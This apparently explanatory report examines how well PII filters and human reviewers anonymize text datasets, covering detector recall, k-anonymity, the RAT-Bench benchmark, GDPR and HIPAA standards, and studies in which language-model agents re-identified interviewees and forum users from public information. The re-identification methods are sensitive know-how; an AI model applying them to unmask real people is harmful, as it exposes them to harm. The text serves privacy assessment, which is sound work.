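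Larger models handle shortened values and missing formats better, but a larger model doesn't always detect more personal data. Burkin tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4, and recall on nursing notes rose with size, from 88.6% to 93.4% to 96.8%. In Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, the larger of two models had lower recall. GPT-5-mini found 86% of Pham and colleagues' lookalike names, far more than the full GPT-5. Newer models have since done better, with Gemini 3.0 finding 92% to 93%.

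The prompt can matter more than the model. Walia and colleagues built a redaction tool, bc2, on GPT-4.1. Its first version left a name in 11.1% of police narratives, compared with 22.8% for GABRIEL, a general-purpose tool running the newer GPT-5.4. After they rewrote the prompts to fix errors found in testing, bc2 left a name in 2.1%. That last figure may be too low, because they measured it on the same narratives in which they had found the errors.

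Using a model to check the identifiers a detector has found lowers recall, so such checks are useful only for reducing false alarms. When Burkin's language model reviewed the identifiers it had listed, it threw out about a quarter of the real ones. Ji and colleagues trained two separate checking models, which cut recall on essays from 95.9% to 86.5% with one and 80.2% with the other.

Combining detectors that miss different identifiers raises recall more. On the nursing notes Burkin used for development, the language model alone found 95.6% of identifiers and a recognizer trained on clinical notes found 87.0%. Together they found 98.7%, but precision fell from 87.6% to 57.1%. If their misses had been independent, they would have found 1 − 0.044 × 0.13 = 99.4%, so some identifiers were hard for both. On the discharge summaries, the same combination plus pattern rules still missed 1,371 identifiers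 in 494 documents, or nearly three per patient.

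## Why people can be identified after every listed identifier is gone

Nadia Brook's job as the lighthouse keeper on Farrow Island identified her even without her name and phone number. Few details are that rare, but several common ones together can also identify someone.

### How ordinary details combine

Suppose the dental clinic publishes a chat after masking the patient's name and phone number. The rest of the chat mentions that she lives in Easthaven, is in her fifties, works as a nurse and once gave a kidney to her brother. In a country of 60 million people, with invented but plausible shares, the count falls quickly:

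| Detail | Share of the remaining people it fits | People left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 60,000,000 |
| Lives in Easthaven | 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 |
| Aged 50 to 59 | 1 in 8 | 7,500 |
| Works as a nurse | 1 in 50 | 150 |
| Has donated a kidney | 1 in 3,000 | 0.05 |

The last figure is an average, but we already know that the patient matches. The chance that any of the other 149 nurses has also donated a kidney is 1 − (1 − 1/3,000)¹⁴⁹ ≈ 5%, so she is probably the only match. If the filter had also masked the town, about 50 people in the country would fit the description.

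Multiplying the shares assumes that the traits are independent, which is rarely quite true. Once a reader knows that someone is a midwife, learning that she is a woman narrows the group very little. An unusual combination narrows the group more than the multiplied shares would. Krčo and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old female chief executive, who is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one.

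Even when a description matches only one person, someone still has to connect it to a name, for example through a local newspaper's story about the transplant. The patient's colleagues could make the connection from what they already know.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate that ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and gender. In a ZIP code with 10,000 residents, the chance that nobody else shares a given resident's combination is (1 − 1/58,400)⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 84%. Location data can also identify people. In one mobile phone dataset, four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people.

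### k-anonymity, and why recall misleads

A table is k-anonymous if every row shares its combination of indirect identifiers with at least *k* − 1 other rows. If a table of patients lists two nurses aged 52 and 57 and two teachers aged 51 and 58, every row is unique, so *k* = 1. Replacing the ages with "50–59" gives *k* = 2, and removing the occupations as well gives *k* = 4. Someone who knows only a patient's age and occupation has at most a 1 in *k* chance of picking the right row.

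Even in a table, the guarantee doesn't always keep a diagnosis private. If all four patients have gum disease, anyone who knows that a neighbor is in the table learns the diagnosis without knowing which row is the neighbor's. It is hard even to apply the definition to free text. A table's publisher can decide which of its fixed columns an outsider might know, but a chat can contain any detail, and a long one contains so many that hardly any other chat will share them all. Lermen and colleagues point out that k-anonymity was designed for structured databases and doesn't account for attacks by language models on text.

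Recall has a different weakness. It usually counts every detail equally. Suppose a text about an American contains ten details and two filters each remove eight.

| | Details left in the text | Recall | Other people who match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter A | Gender, and residence in California | 80% | About 20 million |
| Filter B | Birth date, and residence in a town of 5,000 | 80% | 0.2 on average |

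After the first filter, millions of people could still match the record, while after the second, probably only one could. A filter with 90% recall could protect the person less than either if the one detail it missed was the lighthouse.

### RAT-Bench

Krčo and colleagues built RAT-Bench to measure that difference. They scored each anonymization tool by how many people an attacker could still identify afterwards, using US census data to judge how rare each combination of details is.

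The profiles come from census microdata, which are anonymized individual survey answers. Each test text mentions five of nine indirect identifiers (state, gender, birth date, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship). It also mentions one invented direct identifier, such as a name, phone number or Social Security number. The researchers chose people whose five details alone would identify them with a probability above 90%. GPT-4.1 then turned 100 profiles into transcripts of medical appointments, chatbot conversations and meetings, at three levels of difficulty:

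- At the easy level, the text states each detail plainly, as in "I am divorced."
- At the hard level, it states the detail in an unusual form, such as slang or a phone number with hesitations between the digits.
- At the implicit level, it only hints at the detail. A speaker who takes the BART to work, for example, probably lives in California. Direct identifiers don't appear at this level.

After a tool has cleaned a text, GPT-4.1 acts as the attacker and guesses each detail about the person. If it gets a direct identifier right, the re-identification risk is 1. Otherwise, a statistical model estimates the chance of picking the right person out of the US population using the indirect identifiers that GPT-4.1 guessed correctly. Krčo and colleagues count a person as re-identified if the risk is above 1 in 5, which corresponds to the *k* = 5 that several health and privacy bodies recommend.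 Krčo and colleagues call this threshold lenient, since some guidance sets the limit at 1 in 20.

For instance, suppose an attacker correctly guesses a person's home state, which has 5 million people, their birth date, and their occupation, which 1 person in 200 has. The birth date narrows the state's population to about 170 people, and the occupation narrows those to about one. The attacker's chance of identifying the person is far above 1 in 5, so the person counts as re-identified even though the tool removed their name.

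| Tool | Easy | Hard | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure AI Language | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber prompt | 36% | 63% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic's prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1, Rescriber prompt | 45% | 76% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's prompt | 48% | 64% | 33% |
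| GLiNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |

With 100 profiles, Azure's lead over GPT-4.1 on easy texts is four people, too small a difference to rank one above the other. On hard texts, its lead is 25 people. Azure achieves part of that protection by deleting a lot of text. In one transcript, it masked "youth" and "program" around the word "STEM" and changed "None for me" to "N*** for me".

Most of the re-identification risk in the easy texts comes from indirect identifiers. In tests by Krčo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 missed only 1% of the identifiers in easy texts that contained one direct identifier and no others. When five indirect identifiers were added, an attacker could re-identify 26% of the people. A publisher who measured only the removal of names and numbers would have reported 99% recall. The tools often removed birth dates, and some removed states and race, but they seldom caught more than 20%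 of the other indirect identifiers. In the hard texts, tools such as Presidio also left many direct identifiers in place.

Telling the model what to look for is part of the remedy. Anthropic's prompt gives names, phone numbers and addresses as examples. When the researchers added all 15 identifiers in the benchmark, the rate on a subset of 50 profiles fell from 30% to 14% for easy texts, but only from 56% to 42% for hard ones. Clio's summaries lowered the rate to 4% for both, but they are at most two sentences long and so preserve little of the conversation.

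Azure's tool looks much worse in a test with a different goal. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin et al., 2025) found that it failed to protect 89% of the information in the original text. The two results are compatible, because a text can reveal nearly everything about a patient's illness without revealing who the patient is. But anyone who does identify the patient then learns all of it. Xin et al. also tried synthetic text made with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the result, but this method garbled the content.

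### An anonymizer that needs the right list

Krčo and colleagues also tested an iterative anonymizer from earlier research. One model guesses personal attributes from the text, another rewrites the clues behind the guesses, and the process repeats. The user has to list the attributes to protect.

| List of attributes | Easy | Hard | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 15 in the benchmark | 2% | 18% | 18% |
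| Those 15 and 10 others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| A random 5 of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's standard list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

The method beat every tool in the previous table on explicitly stated details when it had the full list of 15 attributes. When the list was cut to five, the rate on easy texts rose from 2% to 44%. Each text contains six identifiers, so the shorter list covers about two of them on average, and the anonymizer is not instructed to look for the other four.

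The 2% is also optimistic because GPT-4.1 served as both the anonymizer and the final attacker. Nobody can write a full list of identifying attributes for real chats in advance; for example, none of the 15 attributes would cover the nurse's kidney donation.

### What the synthetic profiles leave out

RAT-Bench's rates don't estimate the risk to an average person. Krčo and colleagues deliberately picked people with rare combinations of personal details and made sure the texts mentioned every chosen detail. The scoring also favors the attacker because it ignores wrong guesses. A real attacker wouldn't know which guesses to ignore, and a wrong birth date would lead them to the wrong person.

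Other features make the test too easy for the tools. The attacker can't search the web, and the profiles contain no hobbies, family stories or rare events. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. The researchers tried later models, but GPT-5 often refused to guess people's attributes. Choosing GPT-4.1 was sensible, because a refusal protects people only from attackers who use that model and accept its answer. A stronger model that didn't refuse would probably recover more attributes.

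Some tools' results depend on the country and language. On smaller sets of easy texts, the re-identification rate after Presidio was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while the rate after GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt was between 24% and 26%. *Do Text Anonymizers Generalize Across Contexts?* extends the benchmark to Malaysian population data, with texts in Malaysian English and Bahasa Malaysia. Language models again gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness on explicit details, and left re-identification rates of 23% to 29%.

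### The Anthropic Interviewer dataset

RAT-Bench lacks real interviews, but Anthropic has released some. On December 4, 2025, it published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. Anthropic redacted some details before publishing the interviews.

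The interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final result. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested whether those descriptions could be matched to published research. A model picked out 24 interviews that seemed to mention published work, and a model with web search looked for the publications. The search produced matches with very high reported confidence for seven interviews, and Li accepted six of them after reading the transcripts and publications.

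A match to a paper with many authors only narrows down the interviewee's identity. Some of the six matches were to theses or dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some participants had doubted their own technical skills or criticized colleagues, so being identified could harm them.

Li told Anthropic the next day and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. By Li's account, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." Anthropic then clarified in the dataset's description that the consent covered raw transcripts.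 As of January 8, 2026, it had done nothing further.

Consent does address the legal and ethical question, but how well depends on what participants understood. Li notes that the full consent process isn't public. The script for the general workforce included a promise that answers "won't be personally attributed to you," which participants could easily take to mean they would be anonymous.

Lermen and colleagues later attacked the same dataset with a different system. They chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research.

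| | Li | Lermen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews tried | 24 | 33 |
| Matches proposed with high confidence | 7 | 11 |
| Matches judged correct | 6 | 9 |
| Share of interviews tried | 25% | 27% |
| Share of all 125 scientists | 5% | 7% |

The later study found 50% more matches, but mostly because it tried more interviews. Its system proposed 11 matches and refused or gave no answer in the other 22 cases. Neither study had a list of the true identities. Lermen and colleagues judged the matches by hand and acknowledge that the exact accuracy of both studies "cannot be fully verified." They rejected two matches because the transcripts contradicted the profiles. An attacker who skipped that check would have attributed those two interviews to the wrong people.

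The same team tested its attacking system on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model first removed direct identifiers such as web addresses and account names but kept employers and interests, much as a filter with a fixed list would. The system then named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. People who link their accounts have little reason to hide, so they are probably easier to find than most.

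### When European law counts data as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, data is anonymous if no one could identify a person from it by means "reasonably likely to be used," given the cost, the time and the available technology. When re-identifying someone costs a dollar or two, it is hard to argue that the expense makes it unlikely.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain how the board of European data protection authorities would apply the test. The likelihood of identification must be insignificant, though it need not be zero. The assessment includes everyone who may receive the data, which for a public download means neighbors, journalists and criminals as well as researchers. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try to identify people. It also gives little weight to a contract that forbids re-identification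 unless technical measures back it up, so a term in a dataset's license would not be enough on its own.

The guidelines offer three criteria. Data that meets all three is safely anonymous, and data that fails one needs further analysis.

| Criterion | What it requires | Effect on a masked chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of details about one person (*k* of at least 2) | A long chat will nearly always fail |
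| No Linkage | Nobody can connect the record to other information about the same person | Fails if the newspaper covered the kidney donation |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a meaningful conclusion about a particular person that depends on that person's data | Fails if a colleague can learn the nurse's diagnosis |

The right-hand column is an application to the nurse's chat and not the EDPB's own.

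A filter's recall can only show that a dataset fails the test for anonymity. A dataset is anonymous only if everyone in it is, so one missed name beside a diagnosis is enough to fail. If the publisher can't handle the personal part separately, the GDPR covers the entire dataset. Even high recall doesn't account for details that the filter wasn't looking for.

The EDPB tells publishers not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, and advises them to reassess the risk periodically. In Li's study, for example, the risk could grow because some scientists had described unpublished work, which will become searchable once the papers appear.

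The same dataset can be personal data for one company and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court, confirmed this in September 2025 in a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors to comment on its decision about the bank, then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that such data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, because the codes may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying who wrote the comments.

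The ruling went partly against the SRB. The court held that opinions are necessarily linked to the people who express them, a point that would apply to much of what people type into a chatbot. It also held that the SRB had to tell people about the recipient, Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because that duty arises when an organization collects the data. The court sent the case back to the lower court.

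The same filter score can therefore be adequate for one release and inadequate for another. A clinic's masked log may be anonymous for a contractor who keeps it on a closed system and has no other information about the patients, but it isn't anonymous on a public website where the patients' colleagues can read it. If the contractor is working on the clinic's behalf, the EDPB would judge the data from the position of the clinic, which still has the names.

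The law was still unsettled in 2026. The EDPB's guidelines are a draft, with public consultation ending on October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission had also proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the wording in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, data would not necessarily be personal for one organization merely because another could identify the person. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so the existing definition remained in force. The proposal would have mattered most for transfers between companies and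 less for public datasets, because anyone able to identify the people in a public dataset can download it.

A model trained on the dataset needs a separate assessment. In Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024), the EDPB rejected the view that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must have an insignificant likelihood of revealing personal data, whether through deliberate extraction or ordinary queries, even by accident. Filtering the training data counts as evidence that the developer reduced the risk. But the filter's recall describes only the training data, and the opinion also requires attention to the model's outputs, so the developer has to test the model too.

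### HIPAA and the motivated intruder

The US health-privacy law HIPAA gives hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify health records. Under the first, called Safe Harbor, they remove 18 types of identifier, including names, dates more precise than a year and most places smaller than a state. They must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

Recall is more directly relevant here than under the GDPR, because the law lists the identifiers to remove. But the law requires removing every one of them. The combination of detectors that Burkin ran on hospital discharge summaries left nearly three identifiers per patient, so its output would not meet that requirement without further work.

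Text can also comply with most of the Safe Harbor list and still risk identifying someone. Safe Harbor would remove the nurse's name and her town, Easthaven, but allow her age, job and state. Without the town, about 50 people in the invented country fit the description. If her state holds a tenth of the population, about five remain, and her colleagues could still recognize her. The list ends with a catch-all for other unique identifying characteristics, which might cover the lighthouse keeper, but a detector trained on names and numbers won't flag them.

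The second route is Expert Determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude and document that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone, alone or with other reasonably available information, is "very small", a term the law doesn't define numerically. The expert can use a filter's recall as one input, but also needs to know how rare the remaining details are and who will receive the data. Running a test like RAT-Bench on the hospital's own notes would give a closer measure of this risk than recall does.

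The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data but has no prior knowledge. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records and can question people, but has no special hacking skills and commits no crimes. Krčo and colleagues note that the UK's recent guidance requires publishers to consider what language models add to the intruder's abilities. Li's attack on the scientists' interviews comes close to meeting this test, since it used only public information and widely available tools.

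Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers check whether AI agents could identify people in a dataset before releasing it. A filter's score can't replace this check, because it measures what the filter removed and not what an intruder can work out from the rest. If a trial on 300 randomly chosen records identified nobody, the rule of three would put the share of identifiable people at no more than 1%, with 95% confidence. In a dataset of 100,000 people, up to 1,000 could still be identifiable. The bound also applies only to an intruder with the same tools and public information as those used in the trial, and both will have improved by the following year.

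## What manual review of each task adds

Someone who reads a nurse's whole chat may notice that her town, her job and her kidney donation together identify her, even if a filter flagged none of them. But "human review" can mean checking only the records the filter flagged, reading a sample of the records it kept, or reading every task in full.

### Which records people read

In the earlier example, 20,000 of the million records are sensitive. The filter flags 19,000 of these and misses the other 1,000. It also flags 9,800 harmless records. Suppose reviewers overlook 20% of the sensitive records they read.

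If reviewers read only flagged records and can clear any that look harmless, they return to the dataset most of the 9,800 harmless records that the filter flagged, and precision rises from 66% to nearly 100%. But they also wrongly clear 3,800 sensitive records. With the 1,000 that the filter missed, 4,800 sensitive records stay in the dataset, and recall falls from 95% to 76%. Even perfect reviewers could not raise recall above 95%, because they never see the records the filter missed.

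Reviewing a sample of the kept set removes very few of the sensitive records that the filter missed. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten of the 1,000 missed records, and reviewers find about eight, so 992 remain. The sample is more useful for improving the filter. If several of the eight contain the same unfamiliar type of identity number, the dataset's maker can add a pattern for it and rerun the filter on the whole dataset. The sample can also be used to estimate how many records the filter missed, but the estimate is too low because reviewers miss some as well. Here, finding eight gives an estimate of about 800 instead of 1,000.

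Reviewing every record can remove far more sensitive records. If the reviewers' errors are independent of the filter's, both miss only 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 200 records. This assumes that a flag from either the filter or a reviewer is enough to remove a record. If reviewers can overrule the filter, all 4,000 sensitive records they overlook stay in the dataset.

| Design | Records people read | Sensitive records left |
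| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter alone | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flagged records only, and reviewers can clear them | 28,800 | 4,800 |
| A sample of the kept records | 10,000 | 992 |
| Everything, and reviewers have the final say | 1,000,000 | 4,000 |
| Everything, and one flag is enough | 1,000,000 | 200 |

Few developers could spare the time that the last two rows of the table require. In *Assessing the difficulty and time cost of de-identification in clinical narratives*, removing the identifiers from one medical note by hand took 87 seconds on average. At that pace, a million records would take about 24,000 hours, or 12 years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers could realistically read every record in a test set of a few hundred tasks, but not in a training corpus.

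### When the filter and the reviewers miss the same records

A name that a filter misses because of a typing error is also easy for a person to overlook. To measure this, score each sensitive record 1 if the filter misses it and 0 if it doesn't, and do the same for the reviewer. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the two miss rates and *ρ* the correlation between the scores. A score of this kind has a standard deviation of √(*m*(1 − *m*)), so the definition of correlation gives:

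*ρ* = (share that both miss − *m*₁*m*₂)/√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Rearranging it gives the share that both miss:

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If the filter misses 5% of the sensitive records, the reviewers miss 20% overall, and the correlation between their misses is 0.3, then both miss 0.010 + 0.3 × 0.0872 ≈ 3.6%, or about 723 of the 20,000 sensitive records. The reviewers then find only about 277 of the 1,000 records that the filter missed, instead of the 800 they would find if the misses were uncorrelated.

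A correlation of 0.3 is high here because, with these miss rates, the maximum is 0.46. At that maximum, the reviewers would overlook every record that the filter missed, so they would read a million records and remove none that the filter hadn't already caught.

Experiments on visual search have produced mixed evidence about how often people repeat their misses. In part of *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people who saw the same display twice missed the same kind of target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. But Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite a study in which people looked for a letter T among Ls and their misses were largely random. Both kinds of miss probably occur when people review datasets. If one reviewer skips a plainly written name through a lapse of attention, a second will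 probably catch it, but both are likely to miss a nickname that looks like an ordinary word.

### How much people miss

The assumed miss rate of 20% is close to the average in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008). Clinicians searched 2,434 nursing notes for identifiers, and the researchers compared their work with a final answer key.

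| Readers | Lowest recall | Average recall | Highest recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 63% | 81% | 94% |
| Two, combining their finds | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| Three, combining their finds | 98% | 98% | 99% |

If one reader misses 19% of identifiers on average and readers' misses are independent, two readers should together miss roughly 0.19² = 3.6%. They missed 6%, which implies a correlation of about 0.16 between readers' misses. The true correlation may be higher, because Neamatullah and colleagues built the answer key from what the clinicians and a sensitive program found, so it leaves out any identifier that all of them missed.

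Readers did better on more orderly text. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians labeled 3,650 British hospital records, mostly X-ray and tissue reports. Measured against each other, the clinicians had a recall of 98.6%. Whenever two of them disagreed, one had overlooked the word, and they always agreed on whether it was an identifier once someone pointed it out. Nursing notes are full of misspellings and private abbreviations, which may explain much of the difference, and Neamatullah and colleagues had also added some deliberately difficult passages to theirs.

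Human reviewers, like filters, are more likely to miss something when a document contains more identifiers. In *Assessing the difficulty and time cost of de-identification in clinical narratives*, single reviewers found 95.9% of identifiers. If misses are independent, a reviewer would fully clean a note with the average 7.9 identifiers only about 72% of the time. A simple program found 98.5% of numbers and dates, so it makes sense to leave those to software.

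High agreement between annotators can hide missed identifiers. In *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, agreement between the first and second annotator exceeded 99.99%, yet the second found an average of 39 more identifying tokens in every 500 notes. Nearly all the words in a note are harmless, so two people can agree on almost every word and still differ on the few that identify someone.

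A model can also expose human errors. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* describes 3,000 emergency notes that two experts had annotated. Language models later found nine identifiers, out of 1,928, that the experts had missed. The true number could be higher, because this count leaves out any identifiers that both the experts and the models missed.

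### Rare items are easy to miss

All these readers knew that there were many targets to find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005, using simulated baggage screening, that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not change significantly. Professional searchers showed no reliable advantage over novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be somewhat exaggerated.

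Flagging records less readily is enough to make a reviewer miss many sensitive ones. Suppose a reviewer gives each record a suspicion score. Harmless records average 0 and sensitive ones 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Reviewer flags scores above | Sensitive records missed | Harmless records flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 2.00 | 31% | 2% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling the records apart in both rows. But after hours of finding nothing, a reviewer may start to require stronger evidence before flagging anything.

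People are most likely to miss targets that rarely appear. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted items in 92% of cases when the items appeared more than 1% of the time, but in only 27% when they appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the million-record example, about 0.10% of the records that the filter kept are sensitive. If reviewers of the kept records did as badly as the players, they would find 270 of the 1,000 misses, about as few as with a correlation of 0.3. Reading a log differs from spotting an object in a picture, so this is only a warning. Still, improving the filter can make reviewers miss a larger share of the sensitive records that remain, because those records become rarer.

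Few remedies for missing rare targets have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, and they also caused more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* had some success with planting targets known to the researchers and then giving searchers feedback. The benefit depended on how often each type of target was planted, so planting phone numbers may do little to help reviewers find passwords. Planted targets also don't replace a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did no better than having two people screen each image.

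Feedback can also do harm. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward answering "nothing there" in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Giving reviewers feedback only on planted items is therefore safer.

Reviewers may also defer to the filter if they can see its marks. A reviewer who sees five masked names on a page may assume the page is finished, check the masks and skim the rest. This effect has less direct evidence in dataset review than the effect of rarity does. Caruso and colleagues mention AI cues and computer-aided detection among the factors that influence whether people miss rare targets, but their analysis doesn't test either.

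The order of work determines what reviewers can copy from each other or from the software. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* divided 2,100 pathology reports among three arrangements:

- One annotator labeled the reports and another corrected the labels.
- Two annotators labeled the reports independently.
- A program labeled the reports, and two annotators corrected its labels independently.

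Only in the arrangement where both annotators start from unmarked text can neither of them inherit a mistake from existing labels.

### What a reader of the whole task can and can't see

A record filter checks the dental clinic's files one at a time. Someone who reads the whole "Repair the booking form" task can notice problems that no single file reveals. For example, a support ticket might record a complaint on Tuesday from a retired harbour pilot, and the log might show only one failed booking that day, for a root canal. Together the files suggest that the pilot was trying to book a root canal, although neither file contains both the person and the treatment.

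In *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, two ophthalmologists read all 480 notes after the Philter software had cleaned them and found ten remaining identifiers. Two were dates with typing errors, one was an address and seven were names of private clinics. In one note, the clinic's name appeared beside heart tests that the patient was having there, and this combination might identify the patient.

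Reviewers can also check whether the task needs each file. If nobody needs the clinic's full patient list to repair the form, they can delete the list instead of trusting a filter to mask every name. They can also check consent, since the clinic may have agreed to publish its own code but not the supplier's emails that a developer pasted into a comment. And they can judge whether a mask has hidden the only clue to the solution, such as the apostrophe in the name O'Dowd.

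Reviewing tasks one at a time can miss details that identify someone only when combined. One task may mention a nurse who gave a kidney to her brother, while another, built from the same clinic's files, gives the donor's home as Easthaven. A reviewer can approve both, even though someone who reads them together could identify her. A set of 500 tasks has 500 × 499/2 = 124,750 pairs, far too many for people to compare, so a program has to search for recurring details. Reviewers also can't tell from a task what information newspapers or public registers contain about the people in it.

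Checking for hazardous knowledge requires a reviewer who knows the subject. A software engineer can recognize a password but may not know whether a laboratory procedure is routine or dangerous. Long logs are difficult for any reviewer. The clinicians studied by Neamatullah and colleagues reviewed about 18,000 words an hour, so a 90,000-word log would take five hours. Few reviewers will read such a log with equal care throughout, and if they read only the parts that matter to the task, the rest goes unchecked.

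### Three published pipelines

The order in which people and software work varies widely between published datasets. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, with a screenshot every second, to test assistants that offer help before anyone asks. They cleaned the data in three stages:

1. A vision-language model rated each screenshot's privacy risk and recommended keeping, blurring or deleting it.
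2. Volunteers looked at screenshots that the model had rated as safe or moderate risk and recommended keeping. They decided whether to keep, blur or delete each one.
3. Rules searched for formats such as phone numbers and for certain words in window titles. If several screenshots from one event were gone, the system checked their neighbors again.

Participants review the screenshots that the model would have kept, so they can raise recall by catching sensitive ones it missed. They don't review the screenshots that it rated as high-risk, so they can't return those to the dataset by mistake. Participants also keep control over their own data, and they know things that an outsider wouldn't, such as that a calendar entry marked "Thursday group" is a therapy session. They are less able to decide on behalf of the friends and colleagues whose messages appear on their screens.

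The workload is a concern. One screenshot per second for 500 hours is 1.8 million images before duplicates are removed. Most will be harmless, and people miss the most when what they're looking for is rare. Tang and colleagues describe the three stages but don't say how much each one caught, so readers can't work out how many sensitive screenshots got past all of them.

*EComStage* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for online-shopping assistants, with 4,804 items across seven "tasks", or types of exercise, such as recognizing what a customer wants. Professional annotators first worked through every item to write the answers. The team then cleaned each task separately, removing names, order details and internal company procedures, before putting all the items through the same checks. A language model tested whether each answer still fitted its question, before and after translation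 from Chinese to English. Safety software and a language model also screened every item for sensitive content.

Cleaning each type separately lets a team treat order numbers differently in a refund dispute and in a product question. The check on questions and answers can catch damage from masking, such as an answer that quotes a detail missing from the question. But the last privacy check is automated. Although the annotators saw every item, they were concentrating on customers' intentions and correct answers, so their reading doesn't replace a privacy review.

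Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *SIExBench*, a benchmark of software flaws that expose sensitive information, starting from 157,730 pairs of a bug report and its fix. Simple rules about which files each fix changed cut these to 28,574. DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified each remaining pair three times, and one positive result was enough to keep it, which left 940 candidates. Two people then examined every candidate independently and confirmed 210. They accepted a candidate only if they could name the exposed information, the route by which it leaked and the unauthorized person who could see it.

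This pipeline selects records for inclusion, so a privacy team can't simply copy it. When the model missed a flaw, it rejected the pair, which only made the benchmark smaller. With a privacy filter, the maker publishes the records that the model doesn't flag, including any private ones it missed.

| | Selecting records to include | Removing sensitive records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of a model's miss | The dataset lacks a useful record | The dataset leaks a sensitive record |
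| What people most need to read | Records that the model flagged | Records that the model did not flag |
| Rule for several model votes | One positive vote keeps the candidate | One positive vote removes or masks the record |
| Rule for two reviewers | Both must confirm | One flag is enough |

The rule for model votes is meant to avoid misses in both columns, but the rule for reviewers has to change. If a privacy team removed a record only when both reviewers agreed, it would publish every sensitive record that either reviewer overlooked.

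### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Reviewers can estimate how much two independent reviews both missed by comparing them. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that after filtering, reviewer A finds 16 sensitive records in a set of tasks and reviewer B finds 15. Twelve records are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 16, or 75%. If B's recall is also 75% on everything else, B's 15 finds are 75% of the total, which must be 20. Together the reviewers found 19, so one probably remains. In general:

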